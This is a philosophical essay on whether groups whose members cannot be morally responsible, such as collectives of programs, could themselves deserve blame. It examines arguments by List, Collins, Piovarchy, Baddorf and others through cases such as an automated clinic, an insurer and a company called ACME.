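The argument depends mostly on its second step, which we can test by replacing the members in each example with something that cannot deserve blame. In the university committee, three programs could easily take the members' place. They could score the lecturer's teaching, research and service, produce the same pattern of votes, and reject him just as unfairly. The prime minister is much harder to replace. Suppose that a device controls the prison doors and opens them whenever someone threatens to destroy it. The device has no duty to keep the prisoner locked up and no excuse for letting him go, and we would probably blame whoever gave it control of the doors. So the replacement works best for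 the committee, though it is doubtful that the committee was to blame at all, and it works worst for the prime minister, the example that persuaded Botting.

Cooper comes close to the further premise when he claims that we can describe the tennis club's members without holding any of them responsible. But a description can leave out responsibility and still be true only of beings that are capable of it. The club's members do what others expect of them and make an effort to be friendly. The premise would have to establish that non-responsible beings could do the same, in the sense that matters to the club's failure.

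List has the strongest reasons to grant the premise. He accepts that a machine could in principle be responsible, and he thinks a collective's ability to make moral judgments and act on them depends entirely on its design and structure. He also compares a group's members to the parts of a body. The cerebellum contributes to what a person does, but it is the person who acts, and List thinks this would still be true if some other agent took over the cerebellum's function. The comparison supports his claim that a group's actions belong to the group. But it doesn't show that the parts could be of any kind, since a person whose cerebellum stopped working would lose some abilities.

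Botting, Miller and Ludwig would all reject the premise, for different reasons. Botting thinks that a group's moral properties derive from those of its members, so a group whose members had no responsibilities or obligations could have none either. Miller thinks that the obligations of the university and its members must mirror each other, which is even harder to reconcile with such a group. Ludwig would divide responsibility among the members according to what each contributed, and here no member could receive a share. Copp's position is less clear. He thinks that a group can have a property without any member having precisely that property, but he also says that collectives are not independent agents. He could accept both claims and still require that some members be capable of moral judgment.

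To persuade an undecided reader, List would have to describe how a group could judge that an act is wrong when none of its members can. The compliance departments and ethics committees he mentions don't settle this, because the people in them can already tell right from wrong.

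## Whether a group's moral judgment must come from its members

A group's capacity is inherited if the group has it because its members have it and use it as members. For example, a company might be able to judge its plans morally because the people on its ethics committee can tell right from wrong and use that ability when they advise the company. But groups can also do things that none of their members can. A translation bureau might employ one interpreter who knows Finnish and French and another who knows French and Swahili. Neither can translate from Finnish into Swahili, but the bureau can if they work in sequence. The bureau's capacity is assembled, because it comes from how the interpreters work together.

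A group of non-responsible members cannot get moral judgment from its members, so it would have to assemble it from tasks that involve none. The interpreters are only a partial model for this, since each can already translate between some languages. A pocket calculator does something similar for arithmetic, since it adds correctly using circuits that respond only to voltages. But morality, unlike addition, may not have rules that settle every case in advance.

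### Conversability

List's case for corporate moral agency relies partly on conversability, the ability to answer reasons with reasons. Suppose a company's paper mill fouls a river. The people downstream can write to the company and argue that it is unfair to save money by harming others. The company might stop, or reply that the discharge is harmless and offer its measurements. If a beaver's dam floods their fields, they can only break the dam or move the beaver. List similarly argues that we can causally interact with an animal but can't influence it by giving it moral reasons, and that it can't justify its behaviour to us.

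Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexible purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, a capacity for commitment, authorizing a voice for the group, and constructing that voice. In an ordinary company, the people who construct the voice are moral agents. Someone has to write the company's reply, and that person is probably a manager at the mill who has read the complaint and seen its point.

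The referee worries that an organization is conversable only because its members are, and this seems to fit companies like this one. List doesn't dispute that companies work this way, since he thinks conversability at the corporate level is enough. In a further note to his 2021 paper, he considers whether an artificial system might then be unable to be conversable, because it has no human members. He replies that conversability is probably multiply realizable, so the artificial system would just need a different mechanism.

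List is right that a company can be conversable through its staff, much as it can make a profit through its salespeople. But multiple realizability doesn't tell us which mechanisms will work. Birds, bats and helicopters all fly, but it doesn't follow that anyone could build a flying machine out of bricks. We would still need some reason to think that a responsible group can be built from non-responsible members. A conversable machine wouldn't provide one, because a company that used it to answer complaints would inherit its conversability from the machine, just as it now inherits it from the manager.

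### Grasping moral matters through members

Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that only an agent with some grasp of moral matters can be culpable, and that a company inherits this grasp from its members. Just as Boeing builds planes through its members, it can grasp through them that it was wrong to cut corners. It could then respond by, for example, hiring more experienced safety inspectors. Storrs-Fox therefore worries about companies that give human jobs to AI agents. Stephanie Collins makes a related claim about awareness of oneself as a wrongdoer.

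The comparison with building planes supports this view less than it seems to. No one at Boeing could build an airliner alone, and probably no one there knows how to make every part of one. Boeing can build airliners largely because it combines its members' different abilities. So a company can do something through its members that none of them can do alone, and Storrs-Fox needs a further reason to think that moral grasp is different. Existing companies get their moral grasp from people, but that doesn't show that there is no other way to get it.

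A more general argument for looking at the members concerns how we interpret groups. List discusses Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an intentional agent if we can usefully predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as one. Someone who applies this test to a company can ignore what goes on inside it. *Explaining collective agency* argues that an interpreter can't ignore what a group's members believe and intend, although she can ignore a person's brain processes. Even if that is correct, it doesn't follow that the members must be moral agents. A program that represents facts and pursues a goal might have beliefs and intentions without being able to judge that anything is morally wrong.

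List treats successfully interpreting something as an agent as evidence that it is one, but denies that this makes it one. If the same is true of moral judgment, a company whose letters and decisions look like those of a moral judge gives us some evidence that it is one, but we could still find out that it isn't by looking inside the company.

Hindriks (2018), in *Collective Agency*, points out that existing accounts of collective moral agency don't explain how a collective agent could fail to be a moral agent. He argues that a moral collective agent must have a normative perspective, roughly a point of view on what it ought to do, and that an amoral one lacks this. For example, the partners of an investment fund might all be decent people, but the fund's rules might let them discuss only expected returns. The fund would then have no view about whether it is right to invest in a tobacco company,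 even though each partner has one.

This example shows that a group can have moral members without being a moral group. A group that inherits its moral judgment from its members still needs an organization that lets that judgment influence what it does. Assembled judgment would also depend on organization, but this is no objection to it, since inherited judgment has the same dependence. Hindriks's distinction doesn't by itself settle whether a group could have a normative perspective if none of its members had one.

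### A clinic that applies a moral rule

The court in the discursive dilemma reached a verdict that all its members had considered and rejected. A group can also reach a verdict on a question that no member has considered. Thompson (2018), in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, describes a distributed premise-based procedure, in which a group assigns different premises to different members and deduces the conclusion from their answers. He finds it plausible that a large corporation might work like this, with each department deciding one type of question.

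A clinic could use this procedure with three programs as its members. One program reports whether a proposed treatment is likely to injure the patient, another whether the patient has consented, and the third whether a safer treatment would work as well. None of them can judge that injuring people is wrong. The clinic then counts a treatment as impermissible if and only if it is likely to injure the patient and either the patient has not consented or a safer treatment would work as well.

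| Likely injury | Consent | Safer option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Permissible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Impermissible |
| Yes | No | No | Impermissible |
| Yes | No | Yes | Impermissible |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Permissible |

Whenever the result is "impermissible", the clinic's equipment locks and the treatment doesn't go ahead.

There is some reason to think that the clinic has judged the treatment. The verdict depends on facts that a conscientious doctor would consider, and it controls what the clinic does. It also isn't the verdict of any member. The clinic is a more extreme case than the court, because the judges had a view about liability, while the clinic's members have no view about what is permissible.

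However, the word "impermissible" makes no difference to what happens in the example. If an engineer changed the output to "code 7", the equipment would lock in the same cases. Similarly, a microwave oven that won't start with its door open hasn't judged that starting would be wrong. Functionalists in particular should accept this, because they hold that an output is a moral judgment only if it does what moral judgments do. Someone who judges a treatment wrong will usually object when a colleague proposes it, regret having given it in the past, and defend her view or give it up when others question it. The clinic's verdict stops the treatment and has no other effects.

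Nothing about what is permissible follows from reports about injury, consent and alternatives unless someone adds a moral premise. In the court, the judges accepted the legal rule themselves, whereas no member of the clinic accepts its rule or could understand it. The clinic's moral premise comes from the human who wrote the rule, let's say a doctor.

The doctor judged that treatments of a certain kind are wrong, but she had no opinion about this treatment and may have died before this patient was born, so it would be an exaggeration to say that she judged for the clinic. A parliament that passes a speeding law doesn't decide whether a particular driver broke it; a magistrate does. The clinic does the magistrate's job in a sense, but a magistrate can also see what a speed limit is for. List thinks people can be responsible for what a group does if they carried it out, authorized it or designed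 the organization. The doctor is a designer, so she may deserve blame for a careless rule. Still, the clinic hasn't inherited her judgment in the relevant sense, because she isn't a member. It has assembled only the ability to apply a moral judgment that she made.

The difference matters when a case arises that she did not foresee. Suppose an unconscious patient's heart has stopped. Chest compressions often break ribs, the patient can't consent, and nothing safer would work. The clinic classifies the compressions as impermissible, and the patient dies. The clinic will also give a patient a harmless injection he has refused, because the rule considers consent only when injury is likely. A doctor would see at once that both results are wrong. List makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which face too many possible situations for anyone to specify the right response to each in advance.

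The clinic might replace the rule with a component trained on thousands of past cases and the verdicts of good doctors. List compares this to training a system to read chest X-rays using images labeled with diagnoses. The trained component might well permit chest compressions. But if it can also handle unfamiliar cases and explain itself when someone objects, it starts to look like a moral judge, and the clinic would get its moral judgment from that component. If it only imitates the doctors' verdicts, the clinic still gets its judgment from the doctors. So adding one sophisticated part doesn't show that a group can assemble moral judgment from parts that have none.

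The case would be more interesting if the clinic could revise its rule by dividing the work among programs. One program could collect cases in which the clinic blocked a treatment and the patient died. A second could look for what these cases have in common, a third could draft a narrower rule, and a fourth could test the draft against old cases and reject it if more patients would have come to harm. After enough deaths, the clinic would permit chest compressions for people who can't answer, and no program would need to understand why harm matters. Thompson reports List and Pettit's distinction between agents that are merely rational by design and agents that can also reason, for example by asking whether their beliefs are consistent. He thinks the ability to reason seems essential for moral agency. A clinic that looked for conflicts between its rule and its past decisions would have at least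 the beginnings of this ability.

An opponent can answer that someone also had to choose the standard by which the clinic revises its rule. If the standard is that fewer patients should come to harm, the clinic will never discover that it is wrong to inject people who refuse. It could correct this failure only with a further standard, which someone would also have to supply.

But people don't choose their first moral standards either, and generally learn them from their parents. As adults, they can use any of their moral beliefs to criticize another. Someone who at first cares only about harm might notice how much she minds when others overrule her about her own body, and conclude that refusal matters even when no one gets hurt. If a patient's complaint could lead the clinic to the same conclusion when nobody had prepared it for such complaints, it would be hard to insist that only the doctor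 had judged. The clinic would also be much more conversable. As first described, it can tell a patient's family that the treatment was likely to injure her and that she hadn't consented, but it can't explain why consent matters.

Nobody has shown that simple tasks could combine to produce this open-ended ability. The clinic case shows that anyone who thinks moral judgment can be assembled this way must explain how, and that a rule for converting facts into verdicts is not enough.

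### Members whose judgment makes no difference

Another argument tries to show that members' moral judgment is unnecessary, without explaining how a group could build its own. It starts with bypassed members, whose moral judgment makes no difference to what the group does.

1. Some companies are blameworthy for acts on which their staff's moral judgment had no influence, because a procedure decided the matter.
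2. If the staff's moral judgment had no influence on an act, that judgment is not what makes the company blameworthy for it.
3. Therefore, something other than the staff's moral judgment makes these companies blameworthy.

If non-responsible members could supply this other thing, a company made up only of such members could be blameworthy too.

Piovarchy's *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (2023) describes a case that seems to support the claim that such companies exist. The founders of a company called ACME give it a constitution that bars environmental reasons from its decisions. The constitution might even require the company to destroy itself if it ever sacrifices profit for the environment. ACME cuts down rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. Its employees may think this is terrible, but they can't make the company take that into account. Villagers who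 learn all this may still blame ACME, which seems appropriate to Piovarchy. We would excuse a company that failed to help people because the law prohibited it or it lacked the money, but he thinks ACME's excuse is much weaker. He acknowledges that some readers will disagree.

List can't easily use this case, though he would probably welcome the conclusion. Piovarchy observes that ACME fails List and Pettit's conditions where the environment is concerned, because it lacks either the capacity to make the relevant judgments or the control to choose differently. He says that List and Pettit hint that such companies are possible but think they are unlikely to arise in practice. Piovarchy takes the case as a reason to adopt a different theory of blame.

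An example that fits List's theory would need a company whose procedure bypasses the staff's moral judgment but not the company's own. Imagine an insurer that decides claims with a manual that includes tests of fairness. The clerks fill in the answers and must accept the result, whatever they think of it. If the insurer unfairly refuses a widow's claim, we may well blame the insurer and not the clerk. But anyone who thinks a group always inherits its moral judgment will say that the manual is like the clinic's rule, and that applying it isn't judging. So the insurer example supports the argument only if we already accept that a group can assemble moral judgment, and the ACME example only if we accept that blame doesn't require moral judgment.

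It is also doubtful that a judgment must have influence to be what makes a company blameworthy. Someone who cheats on his taxes without a thought for right and wrong doesn't use his moral judgment, but he is blameworthy partly because he could have used it. Similarly, the clerks' moral judgment had no influence on the widow's claim, but it was available to the insurer. A clerk could have told a manager that the result was unfair, and the managers could have changed the manual. On this view, the insurer is to blame because it had people who could see what was wrong but made no use of their judgment. This fits Storrs-Fox's requirement for culpability, that the agent had the capacity to bring its moral grasp to bear on the act.

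This reply is convincing only if the company had some way to use its members' judgment. If all a clerk can do is resign or talk to a newspaper, she and the public can use her judgment, but the insurer hardly can. ACME is a harder case because its constitution excludes environmental reasons no matter how strongly its employees feel about them. A defender of the reply could say that ACME is to blame for an earlier failure to keep the capacity it now lacks. Piovarchy has several objections to tracing blame back in this way. The villagers blame ACME for destroying the forest, not for an earlier failure to maintain its capacities. The later wrong may not have been foreseeable at the time of the earlier failure. Tracing can also assign too much blame, since it seems to imply that someone who tries heroin once, knowing the risk of addiction, is fully to blame for every wrong the addiction leads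 to. A simpler problem is that ACME had this constitution from the start, so only its founders could have avoided the defect.

Suppose the insurer replaces its clerks and managers with programs that apply the manual exactly as the staff did, and it refuses the widow's claim in the same way. If all that matters is whether moral judgment was available, the insurer was blameworthy before the change and isn't afterwards. The two versions of the company could respond differently to criticism, even though treating them differently may seem arbitrary. If newspapers took up the widow's case, the human managers might be ashamed and rewrite the manual, whereas the programs would keep applying it unless the company had some other procedure for responding to criticism. The staff's judgment could therefore have made a difference if something had interrupted the routine. To show that members' moral judgment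 is unnecessary, a defender of the bypass argument needs an example of a company in which that judgment could never make any difference, but which is still clearly blameworthy. ACME comes closest, but it is also the company whose blameworthiness people are most likely to disagree about.

### Attitudes to propositions and attitudes to people

So far, a group's moral judgment has meant an attitude to a proposition, for example that a treatment is impermissible. Thompson argues that moral agents also need attitudes to people. He takes a sentimentalist approach, in which emotions such as blame, guilt and indignation are essential to holding anyone responsible. A villager's belief that ACME poisoned the water is an attitude to a proposition, but her resentment is directed at ACME itself. Guilt is likewise directed at the person who feels it.

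In List and Pettit's model, a group forms its beliefs and preferences by inference from those of its members. For instance, the court can infer from the three premises it has accepted that the defendant is liable. But rules of inference apply to propositions, not to people, so Thompson concludes that a group can't produce guilt in the way it produces beliefs. As Piovarchy explains the argument, a company could believe that it had culpably broken a norm, and it could apologize, but we want a wrongdoer to care about the people it wronged. Thompson thinks a company can't do this, so we could only manage it, and couldn't treat it as a participant in our moral practices.

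Thompson's objection concerns how a group forms its attitudes, so it applies equally to the imaginary clinic and to a company whose employees are all capable of guilt. It doesn't rest on the premise that groups have no conscious feelings, which a functionalist would not accept as decisive. If Thompson is right, ordinary companies of this type are not moral agents either, so his objection doesn't support people who want to blame Boeing and exempt a group of non-responsible members.

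The argument does show that a group can't come to feel guilt by inference, but people don't do that either. Thompson himself says that guilt must be causally connected to a belief that justifies it, which is different from being inferred from that belief. A company might have some process other than inference that leads from the belief that it injured a worker to a lasting concern for her. Piovarchy credits two reviewers with suggestions about what such concern could be. It might consist in valuing something and acting accordingly, as when a company buys safety equipment for its employees at the expense of its long-term profits. Or it might consist in what the company keeps attending to when it deliberates. Thompson could object that a company might do all this for the sake of safety in general, without caring about anyone in particular. That objection is fair in the case of the safety equipment,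 but weaker if a company follows one injured worker's recovery for years and changes its plans to suit her.

Hindriks seems to have changed his view on whether groups have emotions of their own. Thompson lists him among those who had denied that they do, while Piovarchy credits his 2018 article with an account of group agents' moral emotions.

Another proposal is that members supply the emotion. Thompson discusses Margaret Gilbert's account, on which an official representative, such as a president, can commit the members to feeling guilt together. Mikko Salmela objects that people can't summon an emotion at will, so the commitment gives them a rule about what to feel without producing the feeling. Even if Gilbert can answer this objection, her account needs members who are capable of guilt, and the clinic has none.

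## Moral self-awareness and consciousness supplied by members

Stephanie Collins also thinks a group's guilt comes from its members, but on her account they don't have to commit to feeling it together. If one employee feels guilty in the right way while doing her job, the company feels guilty too, because she is part of it.

### The argument from robots

Collins (2022), in *I, Volkswagen*, starts from a puzzle. Philosophers who want to blame organizations tend to be functionalists, but functionalism makes an organization look like a complicated robot, and we don't blame robots. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

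1. On a functionalist view, organizations are like complicated robots.
2. We do not hold robots blameworthy.
3. The reason is that blameworthiness requires the capacity for moral self-awareness, which robots lack.
4. Organizations have this capacity, because members are material parts of them and an organization's moral self-awareness can occur in a member.
5. Therefore, organizations can meet this requirement for blame, although robots can't.

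Moral self-awareness is awareness that one has done wrong, is doing wrong or will do wrong. It has a moral component, a first-personal component and a felt component. Suppose a man reads that the driver of a grey van knocked down a cyclist and drove off. If he believes that the driver did wrong but doesn't realize that he was the driver, his belief isn't first-personal. If he realizes it but feels nothing, the felt component is missing. Blameworthiness requires only the capacity for moral self-awareness, so he can be blameworthy even if he never thinks about the cyclist again.

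Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, restates her conditions for a member's awareness to count as the collective's. The member must be aware that "this first-personal agent" did, is doing or will do wrong, and four conditions must hold:

1. The awareness falls within the remit of the member's role.
2. The member has it because of that role.
3. The member is performing the role at the time.
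4. The member has adopted the collective's point of view.

For example, an Australian royal commission found that large banks had charged fees to dead customers. Imagine a compliance officer whose job is to review such charges. She considers them given what the bank knew and what it claims to value, thinks "we did wrong", and feels it. Because she has adopted the bank's point of view, her thought is about the bank and makes the bank morally self-aware, even if she joined last month and never charged anyone a fee. A cleaner who finds her report may feel just as bad, but his feeling doesn't make the bank morally self-aware, because it isn't his job to judge the bank's conduct.

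The officer's role exists only within the bank's structure, and the point of view she adopts consists of the bank's beliefs and preferences. Only the feeling depends on what she is like as a human being. Collins therefore thinks the whole state belongs to the bank and can't be reduced to the officer's feeling, any more than a cake can be reduced to one of its ingredients.

### Motorbikes, hunger and humiliation

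In *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), Collins argues that an organization has its members as parts, much as a motorcycle has an engine and wheels. If so, a bank is located wherever its members are. The claim is partly meant to answer people who doubt that organizations are real because we encounter only a bank's buildings and billboards, never the bank itself, and because it is hard to see how something without a location could cause anything. Collins adds that an organization inherits feelings from its members as a motorcycle inherits colour from its parts, so it can literally feel guilt when members feel guilt as members.

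The same reasoning applies to other emotions. Collins imagines that her university drops in the international rankings. As a private person she doesn't care, but the university has a culture in which staff are expected to care, and she feels humiliated as a member of staff. The university then feels humiliated too. It doesn't feel hungry when she misses lunch, because her role doesn't require hunger and hunger involves no attitude she could have taken over from the university.

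If feelings like humiliation give rise to rights, organizations should have some rights. Collins accepts this and suggests that a university may have a right not to be humiliated gratuitously, but she doubts that its emotions could justify a right to vote. Some readers will think even the limited right counts against her view, since it is hard to believe that we could wrong a university by hurting its feelings.

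### Collectives with no self-aware member

If blame requires moral self-awareness, and a group can get this only from its members, then no collective without a self-aware member is blameworthy, however well organized it is. Collins counts the bank's directors, employees and shareholders as members. If programs replaced them all, then on her account the bank could no longer deserve blame for what it did next. This would be true even if the programs reviewed the fees, recorded that the bank did wrong and refunded the money, and even if customers who read the bank's letters noticed no change.

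Collins comes close to this conclusion in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* but doesn't draw it. She says that groups have the capacity for moral self-awareness only because their members can have the feelings it involves. But she limits her claims about machines to present-day ones and sets aside machines that speak for groups. Her conditions also specify only when a member's awareness is sufficient for the collective's, so they allow a collective to become self-aware in some other way. She rules this out only for realistic groups with human-like members, by assuming that such groups aren't conscious in their own right. To apply her account to a collective of unfeeling machines, we would have to add that the collective as a whole would feel nothing either.

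The automated bank could still do wrong. Collins thinks that having a decision procedure is enough for a group to act and have duties. She defines a collective agent as agents united under a group procedure that can attend to moral considerations. This definition doesn't require the members to be moral agents. The bank might therefore have a duty to refund the fees, and violate it, without deserving blame.

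Collins's account also doesn't exempt every collective of non-responsible members. A company's workers might understand what it is doing and feel dreadful about it, but their makers might have designed them so that they can never refuse an order. They would lack the control that responsibility requires, so none of them could deserve blame. But they could still be aware, in their roles, that the company is doing wrong, and the company could then meet her requirement. A pack of dogs couldn't meet it, because dogs have feelings but can't think that anyone has done wrong.

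### Whether blame requires feeling

The comparison with robots supports Collins only if robots already have everything else that blame requires. She thinks they do, because today's complex machines meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, including moral judgment and control. One might doubt that a machine understands its own moral judgments, but she replies that one might doubt the same of a group. If a group's internal mechanisms are enough to give it understanding, a machine's should be too.

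But a functionalist can say that today's machines don't understand morality, even though machines could. This would explain, without mentioning feeling, why we don't blame them. Collins also notes that List and Pettit seem to trace a group's ability to make moral judgments to its members' ability to make them. If so, a company has a source of moral understanding that a robot lacks, and for that reason we can blame the company and not the robot. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations and AI agents differ too much for the responsibility of one to be a model for the other's. List, who thinks some artificial systems might qualify as responsible, could agree that we shouldn't blame present-day robots and still reject Collins's explanation.

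Collins also relies on more direct arguments. One is Sparrow's, that punishment requires a being that can suffer. Another is that blame functions to make its target feel remorse. She takes a third from David Shoemaker, who argues that we can forgive only those who can feel sincere remorse, and that only those we could forgive are blameable. Collins defines a blameworthy agent as one that it is apt to blame, so for her an agent that is not blameable is not blameworthy either. But Shoemaker called his article "Blameworthy but Unblamable", which suggests that he thinks an agent can be blameworthy without being blameable.

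Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, develops the idea that blame aims at a feeling. Something is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. Baddorf borrows another distinction from Shoemaker:

| Kind of responsibility | What we can aptly feel towards the agent |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Admiration or disdain for its character |
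| Answerability | Pleasure or disappointment at its judgments |
| Accountability | Anger or gratitude at how it regarded us or others |

Baddorf grants that collectives can be attributable and answerable but denies that they can be accountable. He thinks when we are angry at a slight, we want the offender to feel something of what it was like for us. If a friend reads your diary aloud at a party, an apology and a promise never to do it again may not satisfy you, because you also want her to feel some of your embarrassment. A company can't feel anything, so he concludes that it isn't an apt target of this anger.

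Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have states that serve the functions of painful guilt, such as making it notice a failure and change its behaviour. Baddorf replies that feelings can serve these functions even when nobody has done wrong. A gym teacher, for example, may embarrass pupils so that they notice their mistakes and play better. He therefore thinks these functions leave out what is distinctive about anger at a wrong, which is that we want the offender to feel pain as part of understanding our pain.

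Many angry people do seem to want this, but their anger isn't necessarily inapt if they can't get it. If someone discovers that her late business partner cheated her, her anger at him is apt even though he can no longer feel anything. Baddorf could answer that the partner was able to feel when he cheated her. But Baddorf would then have to explain why that ability mattered at the time, without relying on the claim that her anger aims at a feeling. The obvious explanation is Véliz's, that a being without feelings can't understand what it does to others. If Semler is right that it can, an unfeeling agent could know exactly how much harm it was doing and decide that the profit was worth it, and anger at that agent wouldn't seem misplaced.

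Baddorf's second argument depends on a theory of how mental states come to be about things. On this theory, conscious states are about things in their own right, while a collective's states are about things only because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way. He thinks accountability can't depend on what observers find useful. Functionalists won't accept the theory, and Baddorf assumes it without defending it.

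Even if Baddorf is right, much moral criticism would still apply to a collective of unfeeling members. He allows that a company's wrongdoing can warrant disapproval, intense disappointment and perhaps even outrage. Collins takes blame to be a bundle of attitudes such as anger, resentment and indignation, so she would probably say that disappointment alone isn't blame. People who disagree about whether an automated bank could be blameworthy or only answerable might then be disagreeing partly about what "blame" means.

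Both Baddorf and Collins assume that real collectives have no consciousness of their own. *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010) reports evidence that the intuition behind this common view is partly specific to certain cultures, and Max Kramer defends group consciousness in *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021). If a group could be conscious even though its members weren't, neither Baddorf's argument nor Collins's would rule out a blameworthy collective of unfeeling machines.

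### Whether members are parts

Berrutti Bartesaghi, in *Constituted Group Agents* (2026), objects that group membership, unlike parthood, isn't transitive. A piston is part of an engine, and the engine is part of a motorbike, so the piston is part of the motorbike. On Collins's account, a baker in Lyon who can vote is a member of the French state. France is a member of the United Nations, but the baker isn't.

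This shows that being a member isn't the same as being a part, but Collins can say that members are parts that occupy roles. An employee's heart would then be part of the company, and the baker part of the United Nations, without either being a member. It is odd but not contradictory to think that the United Nations is partly in a bakery. Nor does this undermine her account of guilt, because the baker has no role in the United Nations that could make his feelings count as its feelings.

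Berrutti Bartesaghi prefers to say that members constitute a group without being parts of it, a sense of "constitute" that she takes from Lynne Rudder Baker. The standard example is a lump of clay that constitutes a statue. She thinks constitution gives a group a physical location, which makes it plausible that groups are responsible for their actions independently of their members. Collins could perhaps adopt this account of membership without giving up much, since a group might get feelings from the people who constitute it, as a statue gets its colour from its clay.

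Kendy Hess also holds that corporate agents are material things. Her 2025 article "Re-bunking Corporate Agency" answers critics who find such agents ghostly or magical, as Pankratz (2026) explains in *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*. Hess says that a corporate agent's material aspect lies in its members. They may live far apart, but a social structure and their continuing willingness to fill roles in it unite them. She counts only people embedded in the workforce as members, so she would presumably exclude the shareholders whom Collins includes.

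Hess's emphasis on willingness raises the question of whether programs could hold a corporate agent together as well as people can. They could if a member is willing whenever it keeps doing its job. But if willingness means the kind of consent people give, a collective of programs might not be a corporate agent at all, and the question of blaming it wouldn't arise.

Hess's view also shows that we can't conclude that groups have feelings just because they are material. She thinks that members are the matter of a corporate agent, but Collins quotes her as saying that groups have no "phenomenal point of view". So even if Collins is right that members are parts of a group, she needs a further reason to think that the group has their feelings.

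### Whether the organization feels what its members feel

The motorbike comparison shows only that wholes have some properties of their parts. A motorbike is red if its tank and frame are red, but round wheels don't make it round. Collins discusses a closer comparison, with speech. When an employee speaks for a university, the employee makes the only utterance, but it belongs to both of them. An objector could say that a feeling likewise occurs only in the employee, and that treating the university as a second being with rights based on that feeling would be double-counting. Collins agrees that there is one feeling and one subject of experience, meaning the place where the feeling occurs. But she thinks the emotion as a whole belongs to the university, because the university supplies the attitudes that make it humiliation and not just an unpleasant feeling.

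This probably doesn't give us what blame was supposed to require. Suppose a widow learns that the bank kept charging her dead husband, and wants it to feel remorse. If someone tells her that the new compliance officer feels terrible, she may well answer that the officer did nothing wrong. Collins can reply that the officer feels terrible as part of the bank. But speaking for the bank is a poor model for feeling something on its behalf. The bank could authorize an outside lawyer to apologize for it, and the apology would be the bank's, but it couldn't authorize her to feel remorse on its behalf. Collins has to explain why an employee can do this when the lawyer can't, and the fact that the employee is part of the bank doesn't obviously explain it. A hurting foot isn't an example of a whole that feels something because one of its parts does, since you feel the pain and your foot doesn't.

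The claim that the member, considered apart from the group, doesn't have the emotion also has a problem. The officer can't feel that the bank did wrong unless she thinks it did, so she seems to have a complete emotion of her own, much like a citizen who is ashamed of her country. Baddorf makes a related point about Otto, a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook. Some philosophers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Baddorf says that, if they are right, Otto has one mind that extends into the notebook, and he and the notebook don't form a second mind together. By the same reasoning, the bank's files might extend the officer's mind, but they wouldn't give the bank a share in her guilt.

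Baddorf's reasoning assumes that every mind has conscious states at its core. Someone who thinks that the bank already has beliefs and goals of its own can reject this, and ask whether those beliefs and the officer's feeling form a single state. Collins mentions one way they could, based on Carol Rovane's view that the periods of a person's life spent acting for a group are, strictly speaking, parts of the group and not of the person. The guilt the officer feels at work would then never have been hers. Collins doesn't rely on this view, and it is difficult to accept, since the officer may go home and remember feeling guilty.

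Adopting the collective's point of view creates a further difficulty when that point of view is morally bad. ACME's constitution bars environmental reasons from its decisions. Its employees may feel terrible about cutting down the rainforest, but apparently not while they adopt ACME's point of view, which treats the cutting as acceptable. Collins's conditions therefore seem to make ACME incapable of moral self-awareness about the forest, and the more thoroughly a company excluded moral reasons, the harder it would be to blame. She could answer that ACME can still be aware of other wrongs, such as bribing officials, and that this general capacity is enough for responsibility. She also counts an organization's informal culture as part of its point of view, and the culture may be better than the constitution. But if ACME were equally indifferent to bribery, and its culture were no better, Collins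 would have to exempt it from responsibility, even though all its employees could feel guilty as individuals.

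## Persons made of neurons as a model for responsible collectives

On Collins's account, a company can feel guilty only because some of its members can. People don't get this capacity from their parts. You can feel guilty although none of your neurons can, and you can deserve blame although none of them ever does. This suggests an argument:

1. No cell in a person's body is morally responsible for anything.
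2. A person consists entirely of such cells.
3. Some people are morally responsible for what they do.
4. Therefore, something can be morally responsible even though it consists entirely of things that are not.

The argument is a reply to the inference that a collective can't be responsible because none of its members is. That inference commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. Cooper's stew was delicious although none of its ingredients was, and if the argument is sound, a whole can also be responsible when its parts are not.

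The example of persons made of neurons doesn't show that any particular collective is responsible. Your liver also consists of cells that aren't responsible for anything, and it isn't responsible for anything either. You differ from it because of what your cells do together, so anyone who claims that a collective is responsible would have to show that its members do something relevantly similar. The argument therefore removes the simplest reason for believing that no collective of non-responsible members is blameworthy, but it doesn't refute that claim.

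### Hume's republic and Brian's brain

David Hume thought that a person is just a collection of experiences, which are related to the person as citizens are to their republic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that a group can be morally accountable in much the same sense as a person, though Hume didn't notice this. People often object that a group has no inner life beyond the lives of its members, but on Hume's view a person has no inner life beyond her individual experiences either. Kantians would reject the comparison.

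Hume's comparison is more useful for defending the idea that human companies can be responsible than the idea that groups of programs can, because the parts of a Humean person are experiences and a group of unfeeling programs contains none. The argument from neurons avoids this problem, since neurons presumably feel nothing. But it assumes that a person is nothing more than a living body, which anyone who believes in an immaterial soul will deny.

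Live Science's *Why 'My Brain Made Me Do It' is Not an Excuse* argues that people are responsible for what their neurons bring about. Brian promises to drive you somewhere but watches a film instead. He says his brain made him do it, because his desires are in his brain and his neurons don't fire very fast when he thinks of you. This is no excuse, because the desires in his brain are his own. A delivery company might say that its routing programs made it send lorries past a school at high speed. If the company wanted fast deliveries and the programs were just its means of getting them, its excuse is no better than Brian's. But we already know that Brian has desires and can be responsible, while it is disputed whether a company run by programs has desires or can be responsible.

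*Socializing Responsibility* (2018) also treats people and groups alike. It argues that if we identify agents by how agency is exercised, we may find that some agents consist of several individuals or institutions, and that these extended agents may be responsible for what happens. This helps explain why a responsible agent need not end at a person's skin. The argument is less helpful for collectives of non-responsible members, because the individuals who make up an extended agent may well be responsible themselves.

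### Little men in place of neurons

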